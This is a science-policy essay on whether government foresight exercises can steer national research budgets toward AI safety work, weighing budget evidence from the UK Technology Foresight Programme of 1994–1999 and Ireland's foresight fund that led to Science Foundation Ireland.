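# Can government foresight exercises steer national research portfolios toward AI safety work?

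## What foresight exercises are and how they can move research money

A foresight exercise is an organised, participatory look at long-term futures, meant to inform present decisions. National governments have used them mostly for science and technology. A ministry asks hundreds or thousands of scientists, engineers, company managers and officials which developments of the next five to thirty years will matter most, and uses their answers as one input in deciding what research to fund. Japan ran its first national survey around 1970 and has repeated it roughly every five years. Around 1990, Australia, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States all launched major exercises, and by the early 2000s most industrialised countries had tried at least one.

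A country's research portfolio is the mix of subjects on which it spends public research money. Foresight's promoters have long presented it as a way of changing that mix, which gives anyone who thinks governments spend too little on preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) a reason to look at it. It is hard to tell how far foresight has ever changed the mix, because an exercise ends with a report, while the money is in several separate budgets, each controlled by somebody else.

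The most often quoted definition of foresight comes from Ben Martin, a British science-policy researcher, who described a systematic attempt to look far ahead and identify the research areas and emerging generic technologies (ones that many industries can use) likely to bring the largest economic and social return. A training manual from UNIDO (2005), the UN's industrial development agency, written mainly for Central and Eastern Europe, distinguishes foresight from forecasting. Forecasters try to say what will happen, while participants in a foresight exercise consider several possible futures, agree on ones they would like, and ask what to do now to get there. Keenan and Uyarra (2002), in *Why Regional Foresight?*, repeat a European guide's requirement that participants spell out what their vision means for present decisions, without which foresight would be hard to tell apart from futurology.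 According to the United Nations' *Technology foresight and technology assessment for sustainable development* (2025), the usual customers are ministries and agencies involved in science policy, including those that fund research.

### From steering committee to priority list

The sponsor begins by appointing a steering committee, normally with senior people from science, industry and government. The committee decides which fields to cover, how far ahead to look and how many people to consult. The organisers then normally divide the economy into about 15 sectors and set up an expert panel for each, according to *Living with foresight*, a 1990s description in Physics World.

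A panel has about 12 to 15 members, who meet periodically in private. They read the available evidence, argue about it, often write the statements for a large questionnaire survey, and interpret the answers. UNIDO's manual mentions a derogatory name for this arrangement, BOGSAT ("Bunch Of Guys Sat Around a Table").

The panels draw up priorities from the survey and their own discussions. In the American exercises of the early 1990s, the organisers used written selection criteria to cut a long list of emerging technologies to between ten and twenty "critical technologies". Critics complained that few scientists or firms had a say and that the entries were too broad to act on. Other panels avoid setting priorities, as in a long series of American reviews of single scientific fields that UNIDO describes. Committees of eminent scientists wrote most of these reviews, and all but one or two committees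 avoided ranking anything. Almost all of them asked the federal government to double their field's budget, but the government mostly took little notice.

The last step is follow-up, when somebody has to take the list to the people who control the money and keep pressing them to act on it. Dutch organisers found this slow, largely because each result needed a "product champion" to take charge of it. UNIDO also warns exercise managers that policy-makers may ignore even a clear list, and that people who work on the low-ranked subjects will resist it. In a review of 84 European exercises that the manual cites, more than 40 per cent fed directly into strategic planning, while 18 per cent had no formal link to any decision.

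### One Delphi question, asked twice

Many foresight exercises centre on a Delphi survey, a questionnaire that organisers send to many experts in two or more rounds. Before each new round, the experts see an anonymous summary of the earlier answers. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military, developed the method in the 1950s so that experts could influence one another without the loudest or most senior person dominating.

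For *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997), staff at Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) put 1,072 statements in 14 fields to several thousand experts in August 1996 and again that December. One statement was about developing technology that could manipulate single atoms and molecules. Respondents rated their own expertise and the topic's importance to Japan, named the leading countries, chose the five-year period in which they expected the development to happen, and ticked measures the government should take.

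| Answers on manipulating single atoms | Round one | Round two | Round two, self-declared specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 290 | 258 | 30 |
| High importance | 48% | 46% | 83% |
| Medium importance | 42% | 46% | 13% |
| Low importance | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| United States among the leaders | 85% | 92% | 100% |
| Government should increase research funding | 53% | 55% | 63% |

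Between rounds, a few respondents moved towards the middle on importance, and more named the United States as a leader. NISTEP explains that respondents who lack confidence in their answers tend to adopt the majority view. Yokoo and Koshiba's *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* found that repeating the questions in the tenth Japanese exercise also drew opinions together, mostly about dates, and that the expected date moved two or three years later for about a fifth of the topics. Some of the agreement in a final round therefore comes from people deferring to each other, and a minister should not treat it as extra evidence.

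The ratings in the specialists' column are hard to use for setting a budget, because the people who know most about a subject are usually also the ones who would receive the money. Of the 30 people who worked closely on the subject, 83 per cent rated it highly important, against 46 per cent of everyone who answered. The specialists may have understood it better, but they may also have favoured their own field. UNIDO's manual reports that in the German survey of 1993 the top experts on energy rated their own specialities well above what other experts did, and that Japanese experts did the same.

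### From picking winners to building links

Foresight came into use when governments were losing confidence in their ability to choose what to support. In the 1960s they had directly backed promising sectors and large companies, a practice later called "picking winners". *The impact of foresight on innovation policy-making* (Havas, Schartinger and Weber, 2010) describes how, from the late 1970s, governments preferred to improve the general conditions for innovation, then focused on the links between institutions, and through the 1990s were very reluctant to select research themes from above.

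Foresight spread as a technique for ranking research subjects in a decade when such ranking was out of favour. One defence was that choosing technologies and markets is different from favouring particular firms, a distinction Harper (2013) makes in *Impact of technology foresight*, a review of the evidence on whether foresight works. Keenan and Uyarra describe how promoters also shifted its purpose from setting priorities to addressing "system failures", meaning weak connections between universities, companies and government that stop knowledge from travelling. On this view, the foresight meetings matter at least as much as the list of priorities they produce. Keenan and Uyarra add that policy-makers sometimes choose the tool first and then look for a problem to suit it.

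Luke Georghiou, an innovation-policy researcher at the University of Manchester, divided this history into "generations". Harper's version of the scheme has five generations. They are ideal types, and a single exercise can mix two or three of them.

| Generation | Subject matter | Who takes part | What a programme evaluation would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Technology forecasts | Experts | Accuracy of predictions; spread of results to non-experts |
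| Second | Technology and markets | Academics and industry | Take-up of priorities; new networks |
| Third | Technology, markets and social questions | Also government and social groups | Breadth of involvement; a lasting habit of looking ahead |
| Fourth | As the third, with many sponsors in place of one | Also, for example, regional bodies | As the third, allowing for what each group wanted |
| Fifth | Exercises built into other strategy work | Subject specialists, interested groups, foresight experts | What foresight added to everything else going on |

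The result of a programme evaluation, a study of whether a public programme worked, depends heavily on the sponsor's purpose. A foresight exercise that introduced many people to one another but moved no money would be a disappointment if the goal was to set priorities and a fair success if the goal was networking. For anyone hoping to shift a research portfolio, the new contacts matter only if different research eventually gets funded.

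### Where the money sits, and five ways to reach it

A priority list does not itself provide funding. Havas and colleagues sort the policy uses of foresight into three kinds, none of which is spending: informing decision-makers, advising them on strategy, and making policy easier to carry out by bringing the parties together. Harper similarly concludes that foresight usually affects innovation indirectly, through other policy instruments.

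Most public money for university research takes one of four forms. A block grant is a lump sum, typically set by formula, that the government pays to a university to divide as it sees fit. Responsive-mode funding supports projects on subjects the researchers choose. It generally comes from a research council, a public body that awards grants mostly on the judgement of other scientists. A directed call invites applications for money that a funder has set aside for a named subject. With industry-matched funds, the state pays part of a project's cost on condition that companies pay the rest. Government departments also buy research for their own purposes and run their own laboratories.

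A foresight panel has almost no influence over a block grant. A directed call is much easier to influence, because an official can write the new subject into it. Matched funding also requires firms to agree, so a subject that no company will co-finance gets none, however highly the panel ranked it.

Given all this, there seem to be five routes by which foresight could change the mix:

1. The government creates a new fund for the priorities. In France a national colloquium of 1982 and its regional meetings, with 3,000 participants, named half a dozen key technologies, and the government then launched national "mobilizing" programmes to promote them.
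2. A funder holds a competition that accepts only bids matching the priorities, as the United Kingdom did in the 1990s. The sums are easy to find afterwards. Whether they were new money or came out of somebody's existing budget is often less easy.
3. A research council keeps its ordinary grants and changes the criteria, for instance by asking reviewers to score how well a proposal fits the priorities. A small change in scoring can affect a very large budget, but it leaves few traces, since nobody knows which winners would have lost under the old rules.
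4. The panels advise a ministry that holds a research budget of its own. UNIDO reports that foresight influenced budget priorities inside Germany's federal research ministry, and adds that it was only one of many inputs.
5. People who met through the exercise form new research groups and apply for ordinary grants. No official changes any rule, and the portfolio moves because the applications do. This can take years, and the grant records need never mention foresight.

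### Additionality

The French government of the day might well have launched similar programmes without first consulting 3,000 people, because it already gave technology high priority as a means to economic and social progress. An attribution claim is a statement that a decision or a sum of money resulted from a foresight exercise. Additionality is the part of a result that would not have happened without the exercise. An exercise can therefore be credited with a large sum of money even when its additionality is small.

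Suppose a country spends 40 million a year on photonics, the science of light and its uses. A foresight exercise ranks photonics first, and two years later annual spending on it has risen to 70 million. The minister credits foresight with the whole 30 million increase. But the total science budget grew by a tenth over those two years, which would have brought photonics 4 million anyway. The research council had also approved a laser centre costing 12 million a year before the foresight panels first met, and another 5 million went to chemists who relabelled their existing work as photonics. That leaves 30 − 4 − 12 − 5 = 9 million, less than a third of the minister's claim. If the ministry found that 9 million by cutting ceramics research, the exercise changed the portfolio without adding to total research spending.

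In real cases, nobody can identify figures like the 4, the 12 and the 5 so easily. A worse problem is that the same pressure can prompt both a foresight exercise and a change in spending. UNIDO's manual observes that demands for foresight often arise from a sense of social or political crisis, and it links Germany's sudden interest around 1990 to the problems of unification and to recession. A government in that position is probably about to rearrange its budgets anyway, so we would expect spending to change after the exercise even if the exercise had no effect.

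Some researchers argue that money is the wrong measure. *Evaluation of national foresight activities* (2006) treats foresight as only one of several influences on public policy and prefers to judge it by behavioural additionality, meaning a change in how people and organisations act, such as a company continuing to work with a university laboratory after their joint grant ends. This standard is fairer to exercises meant to build links, but it also suits their sponsors, because changed habits are much harder to check than budgets. When the first large wave of exercises ended, there was little evidence of either kind of effect. Keenan and Uyarra called the claims for foresight largely hypothetical, UNIDO's manual called the evidence of its worth largely anecdotal, and in 2013 Harper still found only a limited number of formal programme evaluations.

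### What counts as AI safety research, and why a government might buy it

AI safety research is work on preventing serious harm from AI systems. It includes alignment, which is making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and model evaluation, which is testing what a system can do and how it behaves. It also includes interpretability, where researchers study a system's internal computations to try to explain its outputs, and robustness, where they try to keep a system behaving properly when it receives unusual inputs or is deliberately attacked.

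The boundaries of AI safety research are blurry, which matters when someone adds up spending on it. A grant to make a medical image classifier reliable on scans from a new hospital is a kind of robustness research, and so is some work on self-driving cars. Whether a ministry counts such projects can change its AI safety total several-fold, even if researchers do nothing differently.

The usual economic argument for public research money applies to AI safety. Companies are often unwilling to fund the strategic research beneath a generic technology because they pay the full cost and share the benefit with competitors, as an AI company does when it publishes a better alignment method. Two further reasons are more specific to safety. Much of the harm from a dangerous system would fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders of the firm that built it, so the firm has too little reason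 to pay for preventing it. And a company has mixed incentives to run tests that might show its product is unfit for sale, while outsiders have grounds to distrust its own favourable results. There is also a system failure in the older sense, since the most capable models belong to a few companies and many of the researchers who could study them work elsewhere.

The market does supply some safety research. Customers want chatbots that follow instructions and do not embarrass them, and companies pay for the alignment work that achieves this. Public money spent on the same problems may replace private money, in which case it adds almost no research, even if every project is excellent. The case for a government grant is strongest for work that no customer is asking for, such as independent model evaluation or methods for systems that nobody sells yet. Industry matching funds would also be hardest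 to raise for this work.

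## Budget evidence from the UK programme of 1994–1999

Industry matching was central to the Technology Foresight Programme, the British attempt to use foresight to redirect research money. John Major's government announced the programme in a 1993 White Paper, *Realising Our Potential*, and launched it in 1994 under a new Office of Science and Technology (OST). The case for it was that Britain did only about 5 per cent of the world's research and so had to choose its subjects, and that scientists and companies should choose them together. Ministers intended the results to change what the research councils funded.

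In *Science Shaping the Future?* (1997), the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which advises MPs, counted 15 sector panels and over 360 recommendations, to which a steering group added 27 priorities that cut across the sectors. It put the cost at over £6 million in staff time and consultancy at the Office of Science and Technology (OST), and thought the unpaid time of panel members and survey respondents was probably worth more. OST made every panel use a Delphi survey, but the panels made little use of the answers. In *Technology Foresight* (1995), the council of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, called the survey "largely worthless" and praised the workshops. It also noted that every panel had refused to rank its final list, so the steering group produced the ranking that funders received.

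### Where the foresight money came from

OST gave the six research councils nearly all of the money it controlled. In 1996–97 they received £1,254 million of a science budget of £1,312 million, according to the allocations in Hansard (1996), the official record of Parliament. OST held some of the money back for foresight subjects and also pressed the councils to rearrange their existing budgets.

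Ministers began holding back money before any panel had reported. Their planning figures of February 1995, printed in Hansard (1995), included a new line for "Technology Foresight/strategic initiatives" of £20.8 million in 1996–97 and £31.4 million in 1997–98. Times Higher Education's *Funds for science earmarked* (1995) reports that every council except the one for particle physics and astronomy in effect paid a levy of 1 per cent towards it. One per cent of those five budgets is about £10 million, so the levy can have covered no more than half of the first year's reserve. The rest had to come out of cash growth in the science budget, but the spending tables in Hansard's *Science Budget* (1999) show that the budget fell by nearly 3 per cent in real terms between 1995–96 and 1997–98.

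Times Higher Education reported that the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC) had to spend £16 million on priority initiatives of all kinds in 1996–97 and find £11.5 million of that internally, which was likely to mean job losses at its institutes and fewer responsive-mode grants.

In May 1995, on the day the steering group reported, the cabinet minister for science, David Hunt, announced a competition called the Foresight Challenge. He promised "an extra £40 million of public money" over three years and expected industry to match it (Hansard 1995). It is doubtful how much of this money was added to the science budget. The planned budget for 1996–97 rose by £12 million between February 1995 and January 1996, and the Challenge was to take £5 million that year, so the first instalment may well have been new. For 1997–98 the Challenge was to take £10 million, but the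 planned budget had risen by only £1 million since February 1995. Unless ministers would otherwise have cut the budget, most of the second instalment came out of money that science was already due to receive.

### The Foresight Challenge

The Challenge was a directed call, open to consortia of universities and companies whose projects addressed a foresight priority and had matching funds from industry. OST received 515 outline bids, invited 63 groups to prepare full ones, and chose 24 winners in June 1996. Times Higher Education (1996) reported that the winners would share £30 million of public money and £62 million from the private sector. The government gave £4 million towards a £16 million centre for studying blood flow in the brain, whose partners included Cambridge researchers, the drug company SmithKline Beecham and the British Heart Foundation. Another award set up a National Institute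 of Applied Catalysis with 20 companies and 44 academic departments.

POST took the gap between the bids and the money as a sign that the government was wasting much of foresight's potential. The gap may instead show that academics with shrinking budgets will apply for almost any new fund.

William Stewart, the chief scientific adviser who designed the programme, made the best case for additionality. In *One, two, three*, Stewart (1996) wrote that there was no evidence industry would have put in its £62 million without foresight. This argument puts the burden of proof on doubters. Firms had to show matching money to enter, but nobody seems to have checked whether they would have spent it on similar research anyway. Stewart also reported that OST had passed many of the losing bids to the research councils, LINK and other funders, and that many of these succeeded. If losing projects could find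 public money elsewhere, some of the winners probably could have too.

Sources differ on whether the Challenge was worth £30 million or £40 million. Hunt promised £40 million over three years. By January 1996 only £28 million of the science budget had been set aside for it over three years, and early that year Times Higher Education described a "first round" worth up to £30 million over four. I have found no sign of a second round under the same name. In 1997, after the government changed, Labour's Margaret Beckett offered up to £10 million for a new competition, the Foresight LINK Awards. Her science minister, John Battle, told MPs that it built on the earlier Challenge (Hansard, 1998). Since £30 million and £10 million add up to the £40 million Hunt promised, the most likely explanation is that the Awards spent what was left of it, which would mean that two governments announced the same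 £10 million. This is my inference, as Battle did not say so.

### Taking £350 million apart

LINK was much larger and older. It was the government's main scheme for joint research by universities and companies, paid for with public and private money. After 1995 OST directed it entirely at foresight priorities, and ministers began to count its new programmes as results of foresight.

Ministers' totals for foresight spending grew quickly. In October 1995 Ian Taylor, then science minister, put the foresight package at about £170 million, including industry's share. Six months later he gave a figure of £200 million over four years, which Hansard (1996) breaks down into £36 million for research equipment, £60 million for the Challenge, £70 million for new LINK programmes, and the rest from new parts of ordinary council and departmental programmes. In July 1998 Battle told Parliament that "well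 over £350 million" had gone since 1995 to collaborative research reflecting foresight priorities. This is the largest sum that ministers attributed to the programme, and Hansard (1998) lists the items he named.

| Item in the 1998 claim | Amount counted | Public part | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 new LINK programmes | £160 million | Roughly £80–85 million (estimate) | Existing scheme, redirected |
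| Foresight Challenge | Over £90 million | £30 million | New competition |
| Foresight LINK Awards | At least £20 million | £10 million | New competition |
| Not itemised | Over £80 million | Unknown | Unknown |

The named items total about £270 million. Hansard describes the £10 million for the LINK Awards as "matched by at least the same amount from the public sector", but "public" must be a slip for "private", since industry provided the match.

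The missing £80 million may come from items in Taylor's 1996 list. He had counted the £36 million of equipment, £15 million of grants in new BBSRC programmes, and £35 million for an "information society" initiative at the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI). These total £86 million, which would close the gap. This is a guess, but if Battle's officials carried those items forward, part of the claim was ordinary spending by a research council and a ministry on subjects that also appeared in the panels' reports.

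The LINK figure needs the most care, because it is the biggest and because Battle did not split it into public and private money. POST had counted 15 new LINK projects with £67.5 million of public funding over their lifetime, or £4.5 million each. Nineteen at that rate would cost the public about £85 million, and half of Battle's £160 million is £80 million, so the two methods roughly agree. (Six weeks earlier he had valued the same nineteen programmes at £170 million.)

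Little of that £80–85 million was clearly additional. LINK would have kept starting programmes without foresight, and the sponsors were research councils and departments using their existing budgets. The list of new programmes that Taylor gave Parliament in October 1995 (Hansard, 1995) begins with Applied Biocatalysis, which its sponsors had announced that March. The steering group did not report until May, and a programme with two sponsors takes time to arrange, so the planning almost certainly came first. Foresight may have changed which LINK programmes started, but nobody published a list of those it displaced.

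That leaves the Challenge and the LINK Awards, which received £40 million of public money. This is an upper limit, given the doubts about the Challenge's second instalment. The payments ran from 1996–97 to about 2001–02 and averaged under £7 million a year, roughly 0.5 per cent of what the research councils received in 1996–97. Adding the whole public share of LINK, as though none of it would have existed without foresight, still gives a figure under 2 per cent. Battle's £350 million looks like more than a quarter when compared with one year of the councils' budgets.

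Stewart called the £30 million "small beer" and compared it with the £100 million that the particle physics and astronomy council received for basic research. Hunt saw foresight as a way of setting priorities, and had warned in March 1995 that it was not about "massive injections of money", as the journalist Kam Patel reported. The fairest test of the programme is therefore how the other 98 per cent was spent.

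### What the councils did with their own budgets

The Office of Science and Technology (OST) cited the large proportion of research council spending that related to foresight priorities as evidence of the programme's influence. Its first progress report, *Foresight* (1996), said the priorities now showed in the "directed components" of the councils' programmes. POST examined the claim and concluded that the alignment "would probably have happened anyway", and that foresight made a difference mostly at the margins. Flanagan and Keenan, two science-policy researchers at Manchester, reached a similar view in *Trends in UK Science Policy* (1998). They thought the councils appeared to have changed their strategies substantially, but that much of the change might have happened in any case and some was only "re-labelling".

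Neither POST nor the Manchester researchers measured what the councils would have done without foresight, and Flanagan and Keenan admitted that nobody had studied the programme's impact systematically. Their judgement is still more convincing, mainly because of the timing. In February 1995, before the panels reported, OST earmarked £67 million, about 5 per cent of the science budget, for priority initiatives that included genome research and grants for academics who worked with industry. The 1993 White Paper had both created the foresight programme and set the policy of moving towards directed, industrially useful research, so the same pressure produced the programme and the shift in funding.

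Hunt also received the councils' joint response within six weeks of the steering group's report, too little time to redesign a grant programme, and praised it for showing how well they were "getting on with implementing foresight already". The Natural Environment Research Council had recently reorganised its research around six environmental issues and now described all six as relevant to foresight, as Times Higher Education reported. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) found 14 of the 15 panel reports directly relevant to its work, which is unsurprising given priorities as broad as materials, genetic engineering and communications. The councils may even have influenced the foresight priorities, since the head of the Medical Research Council sat on the steering group and the chief executives stressed the councils' part in its report.

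Ministers gave research funders a reason to credit foresight for their programmes. According to Hansard, when Taylor was asked how he judged the foresight programme's success, he listed, among other measures, the number and value of public research programmes that funders had started or enlarged "in direct response" to foresight. A council could therefore help its minister do well on that measure by describing a programme it had already planned as a response to foresight.

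The division of money between the councils barely changed, according to the spending tables of 1999. This is a rough test of foresight's influence, since a serious shift towards its priorities might have favoured some councils over others. EPSRC had 28.5 per cent of the science budget in 1995–96 and 28.2 per cent in 1998–99. The particle physics and astronomy council, whose work had least to do with the panels' markets, went from 15.7 to 15.0 per cent, the largest change for any of the six. These shares do not measure shifts in spending within a council, where most of the effect would have to be.

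Some such movement probably did occur. BBSRC started 14 new programmes that Taylor credited to foresight, and the councils proposed others, including one of £10 million in bioinformatics (using computing to analyse biological data). When an MP asked how the government would stop foresight from diverting money from existing research, Taylor replied that no existing project had lost funds, but that new projects might take account of foresight as old ones ended. Portfolios normally change this way, and the grant records contain little about why.

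### Why other departments did so little

OST directly controlled only about a third of the government's spending on civil science and technology. Departments such as health, agriculture and trade controlled the rest. Since the 1970s, official policy had been for each department to act as the customer for its research and specify what it wanted. Foresight panels had no place in that arrangement. As the Royal Society pointed out, their reports were not government policy, so departments did not have to change their research in response.

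OST relied mainly on a committee of officials, the Whitehall Foresight Group, and a rule that each department report its foresight activities once a year. POST found that the group had dealt mostly with departments' research priorities and not with matters such as regulation, on which the panels had made many recommendations. In 1995 the Prime Minister moved OST from the Cabinet Office, which stands above the departments, to one of the departments, the DTI. Ministers said the move would bring foresight closer to industry. Flanagan and Keenan thought it was more likely meant to suit the Prime Minister's plans for his new deputy, Michael Heseltine, and reported that many people had considered the Cabinet Office location essential if OST was to influence anybody else.

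The DTI was a poor partner. It had abolished its post of chief scientist, and its research spending had fallen sharply as it shifted from developing technology to helping firms use existing technology. POST noted that the cuts to the DTI's technology budget were much larger than all the money available to follow up foresight. In the Commons, the Labour MP Anne Campbell accused the government of taking money out of science in lorryloads and returning it in jam jars. Hunt answered that the science budget had grown by more than 30 per cent in real terms over 16 years. Both claims could be true, because Campbell was counting spending by all departments and Hunt only the science budget, which he ran.

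The steering group also could not direct the universities' block grants. It wanted the higher education funding councils, which paid the grants, to reflect foresight priorities in their allocations, but Stewart conceded to Times Higher Education that this was "up to the funding councils themselves". The Scottish council did set aside £7.5 million over three years for foresight-related research.

After the 1997 election, Beckett ordered an audit of foresight across government and set up a group of ministers to promote it. By June 1998, Battle had reported that departments and public bodies were more involved than ever, but he gave no figure for how far any department had changed its research budget. The government relaunched the programme in 1999 with a different design.

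### The dispute over curiosity-driven research

Many scientists objected less to the panels' choices than to the idea of directing research at all. In January 1996 the MP Nigel Jones submitted a Commons motion that took up a warning from the astronomer Martin Rees. Jones (1996) wrote in *Invention In Britain* that original work seldom fits "predetermined criteria for support" and that heavy management of the councils was endangering it. Council officials had a more practical worry. Earmarked funds were due to rise from about 5 to about 9 per cent of the science budget in a single year, and the officials feared that foresight would further reduce their discretion.

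The Royal Society supported the programme but expected OST's own agencies to feel obliged to carry out as many recommendations as possible while other departments and industry did much less, resulting in "a major distortion of Research Council programmes". It asked the councils to apply the same standard of quality inside and outside the priority areas, since mediocre work on an important subject benefits nobody. In December 1995, according to Times Higher Education, the Commons science committee thought it reasonable to ask councils to show that some spending went to foresight priorities, as long as nobody used the priorities in "too directive a way".

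Stewart replied that the balance had needed to shift towards applied work, though not too far, and that the very best curiosity-driven scientists should still get council support. He also rejected the assumption that researchers who work with industry cannot be original, citing the Nobel prizes some of them had won.

POST found that foresight changed the councils' programmes only at the margins, and reported that some people found this reassuring because it meant little other research could have been squeezed out. But POST also recorded a continuing concern that foresight was displacing high-quality speculative research, and the BBSRC figures suggest why even marginal changes mattered. Much of a council's budget is committed years ahead to institutes, running grants and studentships, and new responsive-mode grants come out of the much smaller sum it can allocate each year. Finding £11.5 million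 within a baseline of £160 million took about 7 per cent of the total but a far larger share of the uncommitted money. Most of that £11.5 million went to priorities that ministers had chosen before the panels reported, so the White Paper was more responsible than foresight for applicants losing out.

POST found that a subject's absence from the priority lists, as with nanotechnology, could be a "fatal handicap" in competing for support. It also warned that a fund that accepts only the original priorities freezes the agenda as the panels saw it in 1994.

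## Budget evidence from countries that tied foresight to a fund or a law

A few governments attached a fund or a legal duty to foresight, while British ministers applied it to a shrinking science budget. Ireland went furthest. Its science advisers published the findings of eight foresight panels in April 1999, and in March 2000 the government launched a fund of IR£560 million (€711 million) to act on them. Britain, with about sixteen times as many people, had attributed £350 million in funding to foresight, much of it from industry.

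### Who asked for the Irish money

In March 1998 Noel Treacy, the junior minister for science, asked the Irish Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (ICSTI), an advisory body, to run a foresight exercise. *Technology Foresight Ireland*, ICSTI's overview of the results, describes eight panels with 180 members, almost 60 per cent of them from industry. Another 430 people attended workshops. The panels worked with scenarios, sketches of several possible futures, and finished within twelve months. ICSTI accepted that they could not match the depth of a three-to-five-year exercise.

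The panel on information and communication technologies had 21 members besides its secretary, and only three of them were professors. It included managers from Intel, Ericsson, Siemens Nixdorf and an IBM subsidiary, and two officials of IDA Ireland, the state agency that attracts foreign investment. Academics had more weight on the health and life sciences panel. Its chairman was a professor of genetics at Trinity College Dublin, and two more members came from the same department. This panel wanted a national biotechnology programme that would train 400 biotechnologists a year and produce 50 new companies in 15 years. Its members stood to gain from their own advice, like the specialists in the Japanese survey.

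Fifty companies produced half of Ireland's exports, and only 13 of them did any research and development. ICSTI argued that a firm with a factory but no laboratory could easily move to a cheaper country. It therefore asked the government for a Technology Foresight Fund of IR£500 million over five years, under the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment, to build "world class" research in selected parts of biotechnology and information technology.

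Other panels did less well. The energy panel, for example, had asked for a national programme of energy research, but the body that later managed the fund could not support energy research until 2008.

### From report to fund in eleven months

The exercise finished in time to feed into Ireland's National Development Plan, a seven-year programme of public investment that the country had to submit to the European Commission for the next round of EU regional aid. ICSTI wrote that the government had timed the exercise for this purpose, and asked the government to make the fund a priority in the plan. The plan, published in November 1999, allocated IR£1.95 billion to research, technology and innovation, including the IR£560 million for the fund.

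Mary Harney, the deputy prime minister, also headed the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment. When she and Treacy took the proposal to the cabinet, she was arguing for a fund that her own department would run. Britain's Office of Science and Technology had nobody in a comparable position. The Irish economy was also booming, and no other department had to give up existing money. In the launch brochure, Harney presented the fund as a way to reinvest the proceeds of recent success (Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment, 2000).

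The government gave ICSTI IR£560 million over seven years, which was more in total than it had requested. But this averaged IR£80 million a year, less than the IR£100 million a year that ICSTI wanted. The first year brought only IR£25 million, according to The Irish Times' *Technology and science awarded £932m last year*.

Harney gave a ten-member group three months to design a foundation to spend the money. Her department's most senior official chaired the group, and its members included Brian Sweeney, the head of Siemens in Ireland, who had led ICSTI's foresight task force. Sweeney was the kind of "product champion" that the Dutch organisers had found necessary. In his Irish Times article *Foundation needed to make State a centre for research excellence*, he had already called for a foundation with its own laboratories and for small teams under outstanding researchers.

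The universities opposed new laboratories outside their campuses. The Irish Times' *Foresight Foundation given task of making us 'trailblazers'* describes a vigorous campaign against them, and Harney admitted there had been "a lot of lobbying". The foundation kept the right to build laboratories but began with grants to scientists working in public research organisations. According to ERCIM News' *Irish Government invests over EUR 635 Million in Basic Research* (2000), the foundation's first call for proposals, in July 2000, offered a small number of researchers and their teams up to €1.3 million a year for three to five years, and international reviewers chose the winners. The foresight exercise had already set the two broad subjects for the proposals.

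### Why the fund has two sizes

Some sources put the fund at IR£560 million, which is €711 million at the fixed exchange rate. Science Foundation Ireland (SFI), which the government set up to manage the fund, gives a budget of €646 million. The difference is almost certainly explained by Media Lab Europe, a Dublin offshoot of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Media Lab, a centre for experimental computing and design.

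| Sum | Irish pounds | Euros |
|---|---|---|
| Fund in the National Development Plan | 560 million | 711 million |
| Share for Media Lab Europe | Over 50 million | 63 million |
| Remainder, by subtraction | Under 510 million | 648 million |
| Budget given by Science Foundation Ireland | Not stated | 646 million |

The Irish Times reported the Media Lab's share as "more than £50 million", and ERCIM News, a European computing magazine, reported it as €63 million. A share of IR£51 million would fit the newspaper's figure and close the remaining gap of €2 million. ERCIM News described the €63 million as coming out of a fund of "over" €635 million, which would leave SFI with about €572 million, far below SFI's own figure. The magazine had probably started from a total that already excluded the laboratory.

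In December 1999 the government announced a Media Lab that ICSTI had not recommended. It promised IR£28 million and then decided to take a larger sum from the foresight fund, according to The Irish Times' *State to invest £50m in European lab linked to MIT*. The prime minister's department pushed the decision through, and the new foundation had no control over the money. About 9 per cent of the largest sum ever credited to Irish foresight therefore went to a project that did not come from the exercise.

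The state eventually paid a similar amount. Irish parliamentary records show that it paid €24.9 million to Media Lab Europe and €10.6 million to MIT between 2000 and 2003 (Oireachtas, 2005). It also leased the laboratory, at a nominal rent, a property that had cost €22.5 million, and promised €1.27 million a year for seven years for joint projects with Irish universities. These items total about €67 million. The laboratory closed in 2005.

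### Would Ireland have spent the money anyway?

The government's brochure described the fund as additional to what departments and agencies already spent. That compares the fund with past spending, so it doesn't show what the development plan would have contained without the panels.

The timing is stronger evidence of foresight's influence in Ireland than in Britain, where ministers began holding back money before any panel had reported. The IR£560 million was already in the national development plan before the launch. The Oireachtas' *Research Fund* (2000) records that a minister, answering questions in parliament the day before the launch, called it a "provision in the national development plan". But ICSTI had published its request seven months before the plan appeared. The request named the fund and the department that should run it, chose the two technologies and proposed a sum close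 to the final one. All of this reappeared in the plan, probably because the government was following ICSTI's advice.

However, officials may have known what the advice would be. The foresight task force included one official from Harney's department and one from Forfás, the state's advisory agency on enterprise and science. Forfás also supplied ICSTI's secretariat and paid for part of the exercise. A year later, the fund's launch brochure listed the department's official as a contact. Ministers may well have signalled how much they could accept before ICSTI proposed IR£500 million. In that case the exercise still mattered, but mainly because it built support for a proposal the department already liked.

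Research funding was also growing in ways that owed little to foresight. The research part of the state's science spending rose by 14 per cent in 1999, before the fund existed. The Department of Education had already launched a separate programme for research in universities and colleges, which ICSTI welcomed and asked the department to build on. The Irish Times reported that the Higher Education Authority, which funds universities, would receive IR£550 million for research, almost as much as the IR£560 million foresight fund. Since the government was willing to spend that much on university research without a panel to choose the subjects, it would probably have found some of the foresight money without one too.

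Several groups pressed for the fund. Forfás (2000) described it as a building block of its own industrial strategy, *Enterprise 2010*. Intel and Ericsson, whose staff had sat on the panels, endorsed it, as did the universities once they were confident of a share. A later minister, Micheál Martin, defended SFI in 2005 by saying that "Technology Foresight and earlier studies" had identified the need for it. One of those studies was probably the Tierney report of the mid-1990s on Irish science policy, from which ICSTI took its scheme for ranking companies by technical ability. In *Media Lab is more than just Bertie's pet*, an Irish Times columnist credited the arrival of Media Lab Europe with forcing the whole IR£1.9 billion research programme on the government. The dates count against this, since the plan came out in November 1999 and the laboratory was announced in December, although private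 talks had presumably begun earlier.

Foresight may not have had much effect on the choice of subjects either. Information technology already provided 40 per cent of Irish exports, and nine of the ten largest multinational drug companies had major plants in the country. Any committee asked in 1999 to name two technologies for Ireland would probably have chosen computing and biotechnology.

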